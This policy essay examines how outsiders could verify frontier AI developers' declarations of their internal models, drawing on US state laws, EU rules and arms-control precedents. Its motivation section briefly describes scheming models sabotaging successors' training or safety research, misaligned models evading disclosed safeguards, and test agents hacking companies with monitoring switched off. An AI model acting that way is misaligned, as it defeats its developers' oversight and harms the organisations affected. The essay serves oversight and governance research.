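# Verifying AI Developers' Declarations of Their Internal Models

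## What a model inventory is and why anyone would verify it

A model inventory is a list of the AI models a company holds and how it uses each one. A company makes an inventory declaration when it gives that list to someone outside, such as a regulator, an auditor, a foreign government or the public. The companies at issue are the frontier developers, a handful of firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train models at or near the highest level of capability anyone has reached. There is no agreed definition of "near", but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoff at one year behind the best existing systems.

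A model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which are stored in files. Anyone with a copy of those files and enough chips can run the model. During training, engineers also save copies of the weights at intervals, called checkpoints (Anthropic says "snapshots"), so that they can test a half-finished model or go back to an earlier state. One training effort therefore produces many files, and some are parallel versions of the model rather than successive stages, such as versions without any safeguards. This makes it hard for anyone counting models to decide which versions to list separately.

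Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that made it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), an early primer, limits the term to systems that only the developer can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) objects that this leaves out models that do safety-critical work inside the company and are also sold outside it. The wider meaning is better for an inventory. Under the narrow one, a developer could remove a model from the inventory on the day of its release, even if the company kept using it to write training code with fewer filters and more permissions than any customer gets.

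### Six weeks of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced a model named Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied the announcement, an early version had been available to staff since 24 February, 42 days earlier. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, therefore gives the period as "at least six weeks".

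Anthropic had seen signs during training that Mythos Preview would be unusually strong. The company worried about damage to its own infrastructure, so for the first time it held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before widespread internal use. Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic then gave it to a small group of partners for defensive security work and decided against general release.

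In the meantime, the most capable model in Anthropic's latest published risk report, from February, was Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as significantly more capable. Even if every sentence in the report was true, someone relying on it in March would have had the wrong idea of which models the company was running.

Outsiders can't say with much confidence how typical six weeks is. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launching it in 2023. The only public figure for GPT-5 is three weeks, which Delaney and colleagues take as a sign that the gap between internal use and release has shortened. But they acknowledge in a note that three weeks is only how long METR, an outside evaluation group, had access before release, so OpenAI may have started using the model earlier.

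Some models may never be released. The November 2026 Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) bases its account on more than two dozen sources. If a company never releases a model, outsiders can't learn about it from a launch.

### Why outsiders want to know

Much of the concern comes from the models' growing use in AI research. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding tool Codex, wrote in September 2026 that the company's Astra model was "probably our biggest competitive advantage" while it was not generally available, and that his team had moved some plans forward by six months. *Living One Model Ahead*, a newsletter essay (Liberty, 2026), quotes that remark alongside OpenAI's report that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents for every human workday. Governments trying to judge how fast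 AI is advancing would want such figures promptly. They may get fewer of them in future because, as Delaney and colleagues point out, companies have a reason to withhold models that would speed up competitors' research.

A research model might also sabotage its successors. Stix and colleagues are most worried about "scheming" systems, which covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. Such a system, if it had access to the training pipeline, could poison the next model's data or spoil safety research, and the damage might carry over from one generation to the next. Investigators would need an inventory of which models had worked on which others to know where to start looking, although the inventory would not reveal the sabotage itself.

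Internal models often run with weaker safeguards than public ones. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026), published in Fortune, reports two companies' admissions of this. OpenAI said its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during a test in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic said its Claude models were running without the monitoring it uses on public versions when they hacked three companies, also during testing. Testers sometimes have to switch safeguards off to measure what a model can do, so neither admission shows carelessness by itself. But a list with entries like "Model X, in testing" would be of little use, because it omits what an outsider would most want to know, which is whether the model's safeguards are on.

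Theft is one reason to verify an inventory, because if someone steals a model whose existence the company never disclosed, nobody outside knows what to prepare for. A thief who copies the weights keeps the model for good and can train away its safety measures. Delaney and colleagues think, though, that an outside hacker would find an internal model no easier to steal than a released one, and possibly harder. They worry more about employees and contractors who already have access.

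The remaining reason to verify an inventory is that internal models could concentrate power. Stix and colleagues argue that if a company's internal models pulled far enough ahead, the company could build up economic and political power without any outsider noticing, let alone agreeing to it. In its summary, Apollo Research (2025), the evaluation group that published their primer, even raises the possibility of a coup by a small group, or one person, in control of the systems. Readers will differ on how likely these outcomes are. The concern is still a reason for an inventory to record who may use a model as well as what the model is for.

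### What it means to check a list

A warehouse owner might give an insurer a stock list showing forty crates of copper wire in bay 3 and twelve pallets of paint in bay 7. The list is a declaration, and verification is whatever the insurer does to find out whether to believe it. The insurer's surveyor can walk to bay 3, count the crates and open a few. If every entry passes checks like these, the list has *correctness*, meaning that everything in it is true.

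Now suppose the owner left bay 9, which is full of fireworks, off the list. However carefully the surveyor counts the copper wire, she won't learn about the fireworks. The list lacks *completeness* because it omits something it should include. To test for completeness, she has to start from something other than the list. She could walk the whole building, go through the delivery records, or ask the forklift driver.

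Nuclear inspectors also use the terms correctness and completeness. In lecture slides, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, ties correctness to the assurance that a state has not diverted the material it declared, and completeness to the assurance that it has no undeclared material. For a long time the agency concentrated on declared sites. Inspectors then uncovered Iraq's covert weapons programme in 1991, and by 1995, according to a timeline from the US Department of Energy (2021), the IAEA's board had reaffirmed that its main safeguards agreements should serve to verify both correctness and completeness. In its glossary of safeguards terms, the IAEA (2022) speaks of "credible" assurance and says that absolute assurance is not possible.

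A developer with something to hide will exploit whichever check is weaker. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that a verification scheme is about as good as its least reliable part. Suppose inspectors would catch a false entry nine times in ten but a missing entry only one time in ten. A developer who leaves a model off the list then has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, however good the checks on listed models are. Hidden models are also harder to find than hidden goods in a warehouse, because weights take up almost no physical space and are easy to copy. Baker and colleagues would therefore rather account for the chips, which are bulky and expensive, and check whether the declared work explains everything the chips could have done.

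A model inventory covers only which models exist and what they are doing, but most other checks depend on it, because nobody can test a model they don't know exists. A correct and complete inventory can still describe forbidden conduct, since a developer may openly declare a use that the rules do not allow. It also provides little information about whether the models are safe. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief for policymakers, notes that even developers find many properties of their own models hard to verify.

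What evidence would make it reasonable for someone who receives a developer's model inventory on a given day to believe that every entry is true and none is missing? The recipient thinks the developer may be lying, can see inside the company only what someone arranges to show, and cannot remove the weights from the company.

### Who is asking

The answer depends a good deal on who the recipient is, because both the secrets at stake and the punishment for lying change.

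Anything a company tells the public about its internal models also reaches its competitors. Charnock and colleagues warn that the split of computing power between internal and public models might reveal research strategy, or alert a rival to a new training run long before release. A description of the safeguards might help an attacker, or a misaligned model, evade them. They recommend high-level summaries for the public, with the sensitive detail going to regulators and trusted third parties. This seems sensible, but it leaves the public with a list that has little detail and no way to check it. A company that publishes a false entry mostly risks embarrassment and lost trust, and only if somebody finds out. However, a published list stays on the record, so a later leak or lawsuit can contradict it.

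A developer can tell a regulator or an auditor more than it tells the public, because it can speak in confidence. Delaney and colleagues want companies to report their defences against malicious insiders in a confidential annex, since a public version would show insiders how to get around them. This arrangement requires the developer to trust the recipient to keep secrets and everyone else to trust the recipient's judgement. A regulator can have legal powers, and California, New York and the EU have all created some reporting duties that touch on internal use. A private auditor has no such powers and can only decline to vouch for the company. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. They judge the top two levels not yet feasible, so for now any audited inventory would rest partly on the developer's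 good faith.

Verification between states has to work with little trust and the most sensitive secrets. Model weights have direct economic value and perhaps strategic value, so governments are unlikely to give a rival's inspectors access to them. Baker and colleagues hope for technology that would run an agreed test on a hidden model and reveal only a small result, such as a pass or a fail. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that current versions would withstand every state-level attacker. It also warns that basic facts such as a data centre's location can reveal strategic information. But states have accepted riskier disclosures before, as when the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

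Penalties between states depend on what the other parties are willing to do. Baker and colleagues list options ranging from answering one violation with another, to sanctions and export controls, to cyber or military attack. All of these also hurt the state that imposes them. In the nuclear case, the IAEA's board can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, whose five permanent members have nuclear weapons while prohibiting others from acquiring them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) treats that asymmetry as a persistent weakness of the system, which states without the weapons have consistently contested. An AI agreement policed by the countries that host the leading developers would invite the same complaint.

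### Regimes that have tried it

Governments have exchanged and checked lists of dangerous things for decades, and most of the practical experience comes from a few agreements.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 committed the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Its inspectors had to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside but had different warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) offers this case as a model of creative verification.

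START, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, cut their long-range nuclear forces. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, set lower limits and expired in February 2026. Both treaties required the parties to exchange detailed inventories regularly and let inspectors check them on site.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans an entire class of weapon. Members declare their stocks and destroy them under international inspection. Inspectors also visit commercial chemical plants, so the convention is a precedent for checking private firms.

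Nuclear safeguards are the technical measures the IAEA uses to verify states' promises about their nuclear material. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, member states without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. Its members have agreed to submit annual reports on their laboratories and related activities, and nobody is responsible for checking whether the reports are true.

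## What developers have to disclose about internal models today

Frontier developers owe regulators some information about their internal models under laws in California, New York and Illinois and a code of practice in the European Union. Nearly all of it concerns the risks of using these models, so a regulator could receive every required document and still not know how many models a company is running.

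### California's quarterly summaries

California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The act's strictest duties apply to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (FLOP), including any fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model). They must also have had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, counting their affiliates.

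California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months. They must summarise any assessments they have made of the catastrophic risks of using their frontier models internally. A developer may choose a different "reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident to which the model contributes in one of a few ways, such as by helping to make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control.

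This duty does not require the summary to name any models, count them or describe what staff use them for. A summary that referred only to "our internal models" would seem to comply, provided it was not materially false or misleading. On a literal reading, the summary can also omit any model that the company has not yet assessed.

SB 53 requires reports on individual models only when they are released, so purely internal use does not trigger one. Before giving a new frontier model to outsiders, a developer must publish its release date, its intended uses and any general restrictions on using it. Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments. A quarterly summary might not have come due during Anthropic's six weeks of unannounced use of Claude Mythos Preview, and if one had, it would not have had to name the model.

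The public does not see the quarterly summaries. They are exempt from California's public records law, and the office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. The public can see each large developer's "frontier AI framework", which describes the company's general procedures for managing catastrophic risk. The framework has to cover risks from internal use and the security of unreleased weights, but it need not mention any particular model.

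Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the reporting form must record whether internal use was involved. Under the narrow definition of an incident, theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer would not have to report the theft of an undisclosed model that had not yet led to either.

The legislature recognised that outsiders may struggle to tell which companies and models the law covers. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether people other than the developer could verify that a model falls under them.

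### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) copies California's thresholds and quarterly summary requirement almost word for word. Developers must send the summaries to a new office in the Department of Financial Services and need its agreement to use a different schedule, whereas in California they only have to give notice. Incident reports are due within 72 hours. The act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

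New York also has a register, which covers companies but not their models. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state opened its registration portal on 10 November and that large developers must register by the day the law takes effect. A developer must file its business names, addresses, main owners and three contacts. It must renew the filing every two years, or sooner if the information changes.

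The act lets the office consider further reporting requirements if it decides they would help safety and transparency, so the office could probably ask for a list of models without new legislation.

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 7 July 2026. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its audit requirement starts a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the definitions and thresholds closely track those of the other two states. The main additions the firm picks out include the audits, stronger internal channels for whistleblowers and a bar on local AI regulation, but not a list of models.

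The audits could still lead companies to inventory their internal models. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), a summary of the bill, an independent third party must carry them out every year, and the act sets rules on access and on publishing the results. The frameworks that Illinois requires must cover risks from internal use. An auditor checking whether a company manages those risks would presumably have to ask which internal models it has. The company would then have to produce some sort of list, even if only the auditor saw it.

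### Europe's model reports

The EU's rules are in its AI Act and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign as a way of complying with the act. The code's safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold.

Signatories write a Model Report for each such model and send it to the EU's AI Office. Under Measure 7.1 of the code, which Charnock and colleagues quote, the report must describe the model's past and expected uses, among them any work it does to build, oversee or test other models. Nothing in the American texts comes as close to requiring the second half of an inventory, which covers what each model is doing. A signatory could perhaps satisfy the measure with one sentence, though. Charnock and colleagues complain that neither the code nor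 SB 53 specifies what information about internal deployment a company should give.

The report is due when a company places the model on the market, and it is unclear whether a purely internal model ever reaches that point. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) cite Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the act, which treats a model as placed on the market once its maker builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Putting a system into service can include the company's own use. On this reading, a model that a developer had connected to its internal coding tools would be covered. But Kwon and Casper also write that for internal-only systems regulators would mainly receive the company's high-level framework, because the detailed reports depend on market placement. These two claims seem hard to reconcile for the same model. Kwon and Casper acknowledge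 that key boundaries of the act remain untested.

Article 52 of the act also requires companies to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the FLOP threshold or will cross it, and the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk. The list identifies individual models but does not record how their developers use them. It is again unclear whether these requirements cover purely internal models.

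### Federal rules, past and proposed

For a little over a year, the US government had a reporting rule that came closer to an inventory than the state laws do. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The reports had to cover training plans, who owned and possessed the model weights, how companies protected the weights, and the results of safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not finalized that rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

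In July 2023 Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly argued that the federal government should run a national registry of large models, but Congress did not create one.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in September 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would let the Department of Energy obtain a developer's code, training data and weights on request. That is far deeper access than any state law gives regulators. Kwon and Casper find a weakness in the bill's definition of "deploy", which covers only releases outside the developer's custody. A company that refused to cooperate could be barred from releasing its model, but this would not deter a company that had no plans to release it.

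### Three gaps

Kwon and Casper examined that bill alongside the European rules and the California and New York laws. In all of them they found three gaps, which they call scope ambiguity, static compliance criteria and information asymmetry. They trace all three to product regulation, where a company develops a product, then sells it, and most of its duties to the regulator arise at the point of sale.

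Scope ambiguity is uncertainty about whether a rule applies to a given internal use. California and New York both require developers to describe how they review their risk assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively internally", but neither state defines "extensively". If a developer gives a new model to forty researchers for two weeks, then to every engineer in the company, extensive use might begin with the researchers, with the engineers, or only once the company depends on the model's work.

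The texts of both laws suggest that this ambiguity matters less than Kwon and Casper imply when they call it the critical one. The word "extensively" appears in the requirement that developers describe their review procedure, but not in the requirement to send quarterly summaries, which covers internal use of any extent. The summaries would therefore cover the forty researchers' use if the company had assessed it.

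The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems built and used solely for scientific research and development, and a developer might try to claim this exemption for its in-house coding agent. Kwon and Casper think the exemption should not cover work on commercial models, because the company is then developing a product.

Static compliance is a problem because internal models keep changing. Kwon and Casper give the example of a model that a company assesses in January. Throughout February, staff fine-tune it daily, connect it to new tools and change how they work with it. By March it may be much more capable than the model the company assessed. Yet the company decides for itself what counts as a substantial modification. If it sets the threshold at a five-point rise on some test, ten changes worth two points each would raise the score by twenty points without any one of them counting.

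The state laws are weaker than Kwon and Casper acknowledge. Under both, a company must publish a new transparency report for a substantially modified model only if it releases the model to outsiders, and the company's own criteria determine which modifications are substantial. If the model stays inside the company, the company doesn't have to publish a new report. The next quarterly summary is the only scheduled document that might mention the change, and it need not include any of the underlying test results.

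The European code handles the January model somewhat better. Signatories must update a Model Report when a model's capabilities change materially, and the code cites access to additional tools as an example. But the duty begins only when the company judges that it has "reasonable grounds to believe" its earlier safety justification no longer holds. A company can also split one assessed model into variants for different teams. Each variant then changes separately, so a single assessment from January would be a poor guide to any of them.

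Information asymmetry is the gap that bears most directly on an inventory. When a company releases a model, customers complain about it, researchers test it and journalists write about it, regardless of what the company discloses. A purely internal model produces none of these signals. Kwon and Casper describe the result as circular. A regulator needs to know how much computing went into a model and what the company uses it for to establish that the law covers it, but cannot demand those facts until it has done so. Under the Senate bill, a company could break the law for years while running a powerful internal model, and nobody would find out unless an employee spoke up or the company released the model.

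From January, New York's register will show the state which companies to contact and whom to ask for, but not which models to ask about. Neither state law provides a way to check whether a summary matches what goes on inside the company.

Regulators of other dangerous industries get information earlier. Kwon and Casper note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has inspectors on site at nuclear facilities, and that drug companies must submit detailed trial protocols to the Food and Drug Administration before testing begins. These regimes also have to protect trade secrets, so trade secrecy alone doesn't explain why AI developers disclose so little.

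Kwon and Casper describe possible remedies without choosing between them. A law could impose duties based on what a model is used for, such as work that the company relies on or tasks that involve sensitive infrastructure. This targets the right models, but regulators would depend on companies to report those uses honestly. Or duties could begin once a company has used a set amount of computing power to run a model. That would be harder to game, but it could cover a harmless model that staff use all day and miss a dangerous one that they use rarely. Companies might instead have to keep auditable logs of every modification, which would suit models that change weekly, but regulators would need enough expertise to read the logs.

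### What companies volunteer

Developers also publish some facts about internal models that no law specifically requires them to disclose, and Charnock and colleagues collect several examples. OpenAI wrote that its researchers had used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for later Codex releases. Anthropic disclosed that its staff used Mythos Preview widely during the later stages of its development and reported an average fourfold productivity gain. In its safety policy, Anthropic also promises that its risk reports will cover internal models that may pose risks beyond those of its public models.

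Disclosures like these give outsiders something to check for correctness, but they are almost useless for checking completeness, because each covers a model the company chose to discuss.

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave the evaluation group METR access to their most capable internal models. Charnock and colleagues call the resulting report the first cross-company assessment of risk from internal deployment. Working with the models provides much better evidence than reading about them, but access to one strong model does not show that a company has no stronger one.

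### A fuller disclosure, and what it would cost

Charnock and colleagues propose a standard set of questions for developers to answer about internally deployed models. They define these as models a company uses for "privileged tasks", meaning AI research, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research or maintaining the company's core infrastructure.

The definition depends on use, so it leaves out a finished model in storage. Charnock and colleagues treat unreleased models as a related but separate problem, and they expect that a developer with an exclusive model will very probably use it for privileged tasks anyway. That is plausible, but an inventory should still include idle models, because a thief could take one or the company could start using it the next day.

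The questions fall into four categories, and each category carries some risk for the company that answers.

| Category | Examples of what a developer would report | Main risk to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones; scores on tests of AI research skill; the share of computing for running models in-house that goes to internally deployed ones | Competitors learn its research strategy |
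| Usage | Types of task; how long models work without human steering; the share of changes to training systems that a human expert reviews | Competitors learn its methods; high autonomy attracts scrutiny |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring; attempts to defeat the monitoring; scores on tests for misalignment | Attackers or misaligned models learn how to evade the safeguards |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; roughly how many staff have access and how senior they are; how often the company reviews its rules | Weak internal processes become known |

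Charnock and colleagues would start with four questions that they think would burden companies little. Developers would report how their internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models and what safety mitigations are in place. They would also report which worrying behaviours they monitor, how they plan to respond to them, and what share of changes to the training pipeline human experts review. That share might have to stay in private reports to regulators, since publishing a low figure would reveal a weakness.

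Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. Charnock and colleagues prefer a regular report to a section in the document that accompanies each release, because that document can easily omit research that did not feed into the released model. They also want companies to report any new privileged use, even one that seems to fit within an earlier safety argument. They concede that new uses may be frequent and that companies might rush the reports as a result.

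Even this proposal does not include an inventory of internal models. Charnock and colleagues considered asking how many internal deployments a company has running at once and how long each has lasted, but gave those questions lower priority than what the models do and how the company monitors them. That is reasonable if the aim is to judge risk, but a developer could answer every question in the table for its internal models as a group without revealing how many there are.

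Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would find the reports hard to verify, and that a developer could understate its risks. They think developers have weak incentives to mislead, because the safety frameworks they must publish leave a written record that regulators can use if a claim later proves false or incomplete. This seems optimistic when a developer leaves a model out of its reports, because the record would help only if someone came across evidence that the model existed.

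A duty to disclose might also discourage companies from examining their own practices closely, because they would have to report whatever they learned. Charnock and colleagues raise this concern and also warn that developers may treat a list of recommended disclosures as the most they need to do.

The paper does not estimate how much staff time or money reporting requires. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost to come at the start, from "constructing and reconciling an inventory" of internally deployed models and setting up a reporting process. Later reports should cost less because developers can reuse test results and safety documents they already produce. If they are right about the upfront cost, some developers may not yet have a reconciled list of their internal models, even for their own use.

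## What counts as one model

Suppose a developer finishes a large training run that produced 300 checkpoints. Engineers then start 12 branches of reinforcement learning, which is further training that rewards a model for good results. They also make 40 fine-tuned versions for particular jobs and 3 compressed versions that are cheap to run. They install each compressed version in 5 data centres.

The developer has 355 models if each weight file counts as one (300 + 12 + 40 + 3), 15 if each deployed copy does (3 × 5), and 1 if each training run does. It could truthfully declare any of these numbers. If it declared "one model" and an inspector then found 355 files, she could not call the declaration false or tell whether a 356th file was a violation.

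The Moscow Treaty of 2002 had this flaw. It limited the United States and Russia to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each but did not define the term, so neither country could have accused the other of miscounting. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*, the United States counted the weapons it stored near its bombers, while Russia counted no bomber weapons because none were on the planes.

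### What a training run leaves behind

Some of the 300 checkpoints matter more than others. The early ones are weak, but the last few may be almost as capable as the finished model.

Fine-tuning usually takes far less computing than the original training run, but it can change a model's behaviour a great deal. Fine-tuned "helpful-only" versions, which Kwon and Casper describe as designed to comply with any request, matter especially for an inventory. Kwon and Casper report that companies often use these versions for internal research.

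An adapter is a small file of extra weights that engineers train while leaving the original weights unchanged. In the usual method, the adapter adds the product of two thin tables to one large table of original weights. A table with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns holds 100 million numbers. An adapter for it might consist of a 10,000 by 16 table and a 16 by 10,000 table, which together hold 320,000 numbers, about 0.3% of the original. The adapter does nothing by itself, but a computer that loads it with the base model runs a fine-tuned version. The 40 fine-tuned versions in the example could therefore be 40 huge files or 40 small ones that all depend on the same base model.

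A quantised copy of a model stores each weight less precisely, for example in 4 bits instead of 16, which cuts the file to about a quarter of its size. The copy behaves much like the original, but a byte-by-byte comparison would not match the two files.

A distilled model is a separate model that engineers train to imitate the outputs of a stronger model. It is usually smaller and has its own training run. It does not have to share any weights with the stronger model, so comparing the two models' weights would not reveal the connection.

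Finally, engineers can combine a model with tools and written instructions without changing any weights. The same weights might answer questions in a chat window or, with the right permissions, edit the company's code and launch training runs. Kwon and Casper add that some employees can rewrite an internal model's instructions, and that one AI system may select which others to call. The boundaries between systems in such a network are hard to define.

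### Four ways to count

Counting weight files is definite, since two files are either identical or they aren't. But changing a single weight makes a new file, and the developer can exploit this. It could list all 355 files and put a helpful-only version on line 317 under the label "fine-tune 5", where nobody would have a reason to look. It could also leave 40 versions off the list by describing its adapters as settings rather than models. A list of files also omits what each model is connected to.

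Counting training runs, the rule European regulators have chosen, gives a much shorter list. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run" (quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*). Whatever the original developer does to the model afterwards is part of the same lifecycle and never makes a new model, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick.

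Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the threshold is high so that most people who fine-tune models don't become providers. If the original run took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, an outside company would have a new model once it used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The original developer could use ten times that amount on reinforcement learning and still have the same model.

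In the example, this rule would let the developer truthfully list a single entry without disclosing the 12 branches or any of the 40 fine-tuned versions. A distilled model would get its own entry only if its training run was large enough for the rules to cover it. The rule's main advantage is that a large training run is harder to conceal than a file, because it occupies many chips for weeks or months.

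Measured capability is closer to what regulators care about. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) propose a version of this rule for a national register. They point out that "GPT-3" originally referred to 8 models, the largest more than a thousand times the size of the smallest, and that at least 50 models later went by the name. Under their proposal, a developer could register a family of models together, as the US Food and Drug Administration lets a company register one drug in several strengths. The developer would give full details only for the most capable models in the family. A new version would need a full entry if it exceeded the previous best by, say, 20% in size, training compute, training data or some dangerous skill. For other versions, the developer would report only a name.

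McKernon and colleagues recognize that developers would be tempted to put all their models into one family. They propose holding every member to the strictest requirements that apply to any of them, so that a developer with one dangerous model would want to keep its harmless ones separate. The incentive is clever, but it works only if the requirements are burdensome enough to be worth avoiding. The 20% rule also has a loophole. If the comparison is always with the latest best version, four successive increases of 19% would double a model's size without requiring a full entry.

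A more basic problem with capability as a unit is that somebody has to measure it. McKernon and colleagues judged the tests available in 2024 inadequate and used size, compute and data as substitutes. Even with better tests, a model's score depends on the tools it has and how long it may work on each problem. A developer could get a low score by testing a model without the tools that its own staff give it. The proposed register would also cover only models about to be released to the public, so it would have to be extended to cover internal ones.

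Counting deployed copies shows where models are running. The example reaches 15 by counting each version once per site, because a data centre may run hundreds of copies of one version and change the number from hour to hour. Counting deployed copies omits the 352 files that nobody is serving, including any helpful-only version that a thief might want. A developer could also keep a model out of the count by unloading it the night before and loading it again the next morning.

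Similarly, the Federation of American Scientists (2010) reports that under the Moscow Treaty, the United States moved large numbers of nuclear weapons from its bomber bases to central storage, so that only the weapons left at the bases counted. The treaty allowed this, but the move took years, whereas reloading a model might take minutes.

### How treaties chose their units

Arms control negotiators often chose units that inspectors could count over units that measured the danger more accurately. Under START, each side counted the other's missile launchers and bombers and multiplied by a fixed number of warheads for each type. This was practical, since satellites can photograph a missile silo but not the warheads inside the missile, but the totals were inaccurate. Pifer (2010) notes in *New START* that by July 2009 the United States counted as having more than 5,900 warheads under this rule,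 when it had actually deployed about 2,200.

New START replaced this with the real number of warheads on each missile, and in return the parties had to accept more warhead inspections. Before an inspection, the host told the inspectors how many warheads each missile at the base carried. The inspectors then chose one missile at random and checked it. They could do this up to ten times a year.

The *New START Treaty* kept a fixed warhead count for bombers. Each deployed heavy bomber counts as one warhead, although the Federation of American Scientists says these planes can carry 6 to 20 weapons each. Pifer (2016) estimates that each country could therefore have 1,800 to 2,000 warheads while staying within the treaty's limit of 1,550.

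This generous rule has two explanations. The strategic one is that a bomber needs eight to ten hours to reach its target and a missile only 15 to 30 minutes, so bombers are less suited to a surprise attack and should count for less. The practical one is that neither country kept nuclear weapons on its bombers from day to day, so inspectors counting real loads would always have found zero. The parties needed some number, and the Congressional Research Service calls the one they picked "arbitrary". Pifer has given both explanations, but he favoured the practical one in his article from the month the treaty was signed. The limits of satellites also support the practical explanation. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that satellites could track how many bombers Russia had but not how many warheads it kept at the bases.

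The treaty also counted every warhead on a long-range ballistic missile as nuclear, even if it was conventional. Pifer explains that telling the two apart would have required much more intrusive inspections, and that neither side expected to have many conventional warheads.

Nuclear safeguards use a unit called the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. The IAEA plans its inspections so that nobody could divert this much between visits without being caught. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, calculates that the IAEA would have to inspect about twice as often to use the lower figure. The agency is short of money, so any change would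 be a political fight. The 8 kg figure therefore depends partly on a judgement about physics and partly on the agency's inspection budget.

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how useful they are for weapons and how widely industry uses them, and sets thresholds by weight. For the most tightly controlled Schedule 2 chemicals, its *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires a declaration from any site with a plant that handles more than 1 kg a year, and makes the site subject to inspection above 10 kg. For Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry uses in bulk, inspections start at 200 tonnes, according to the UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016).

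Several details of the chemical rules would help with the 355 files:

- A Schedule 2 site must declare if it exceeded the threshold in any of the previous three years or expects to in the next one, so its owner gains little by pausing production before a count. A model inventory could likewise cover every model that ran during the past quarter, which would defeat the trick of unloading one overnight.
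- Weak mixtures of Schedule 2 chemicals are generally exempt, unless someone could recover enough of the chemical easily enough to pose a risk. By the same reasoning, a developer could report its early checkpoints as a single total and list individually only those that a little more training would turn into the finished model.
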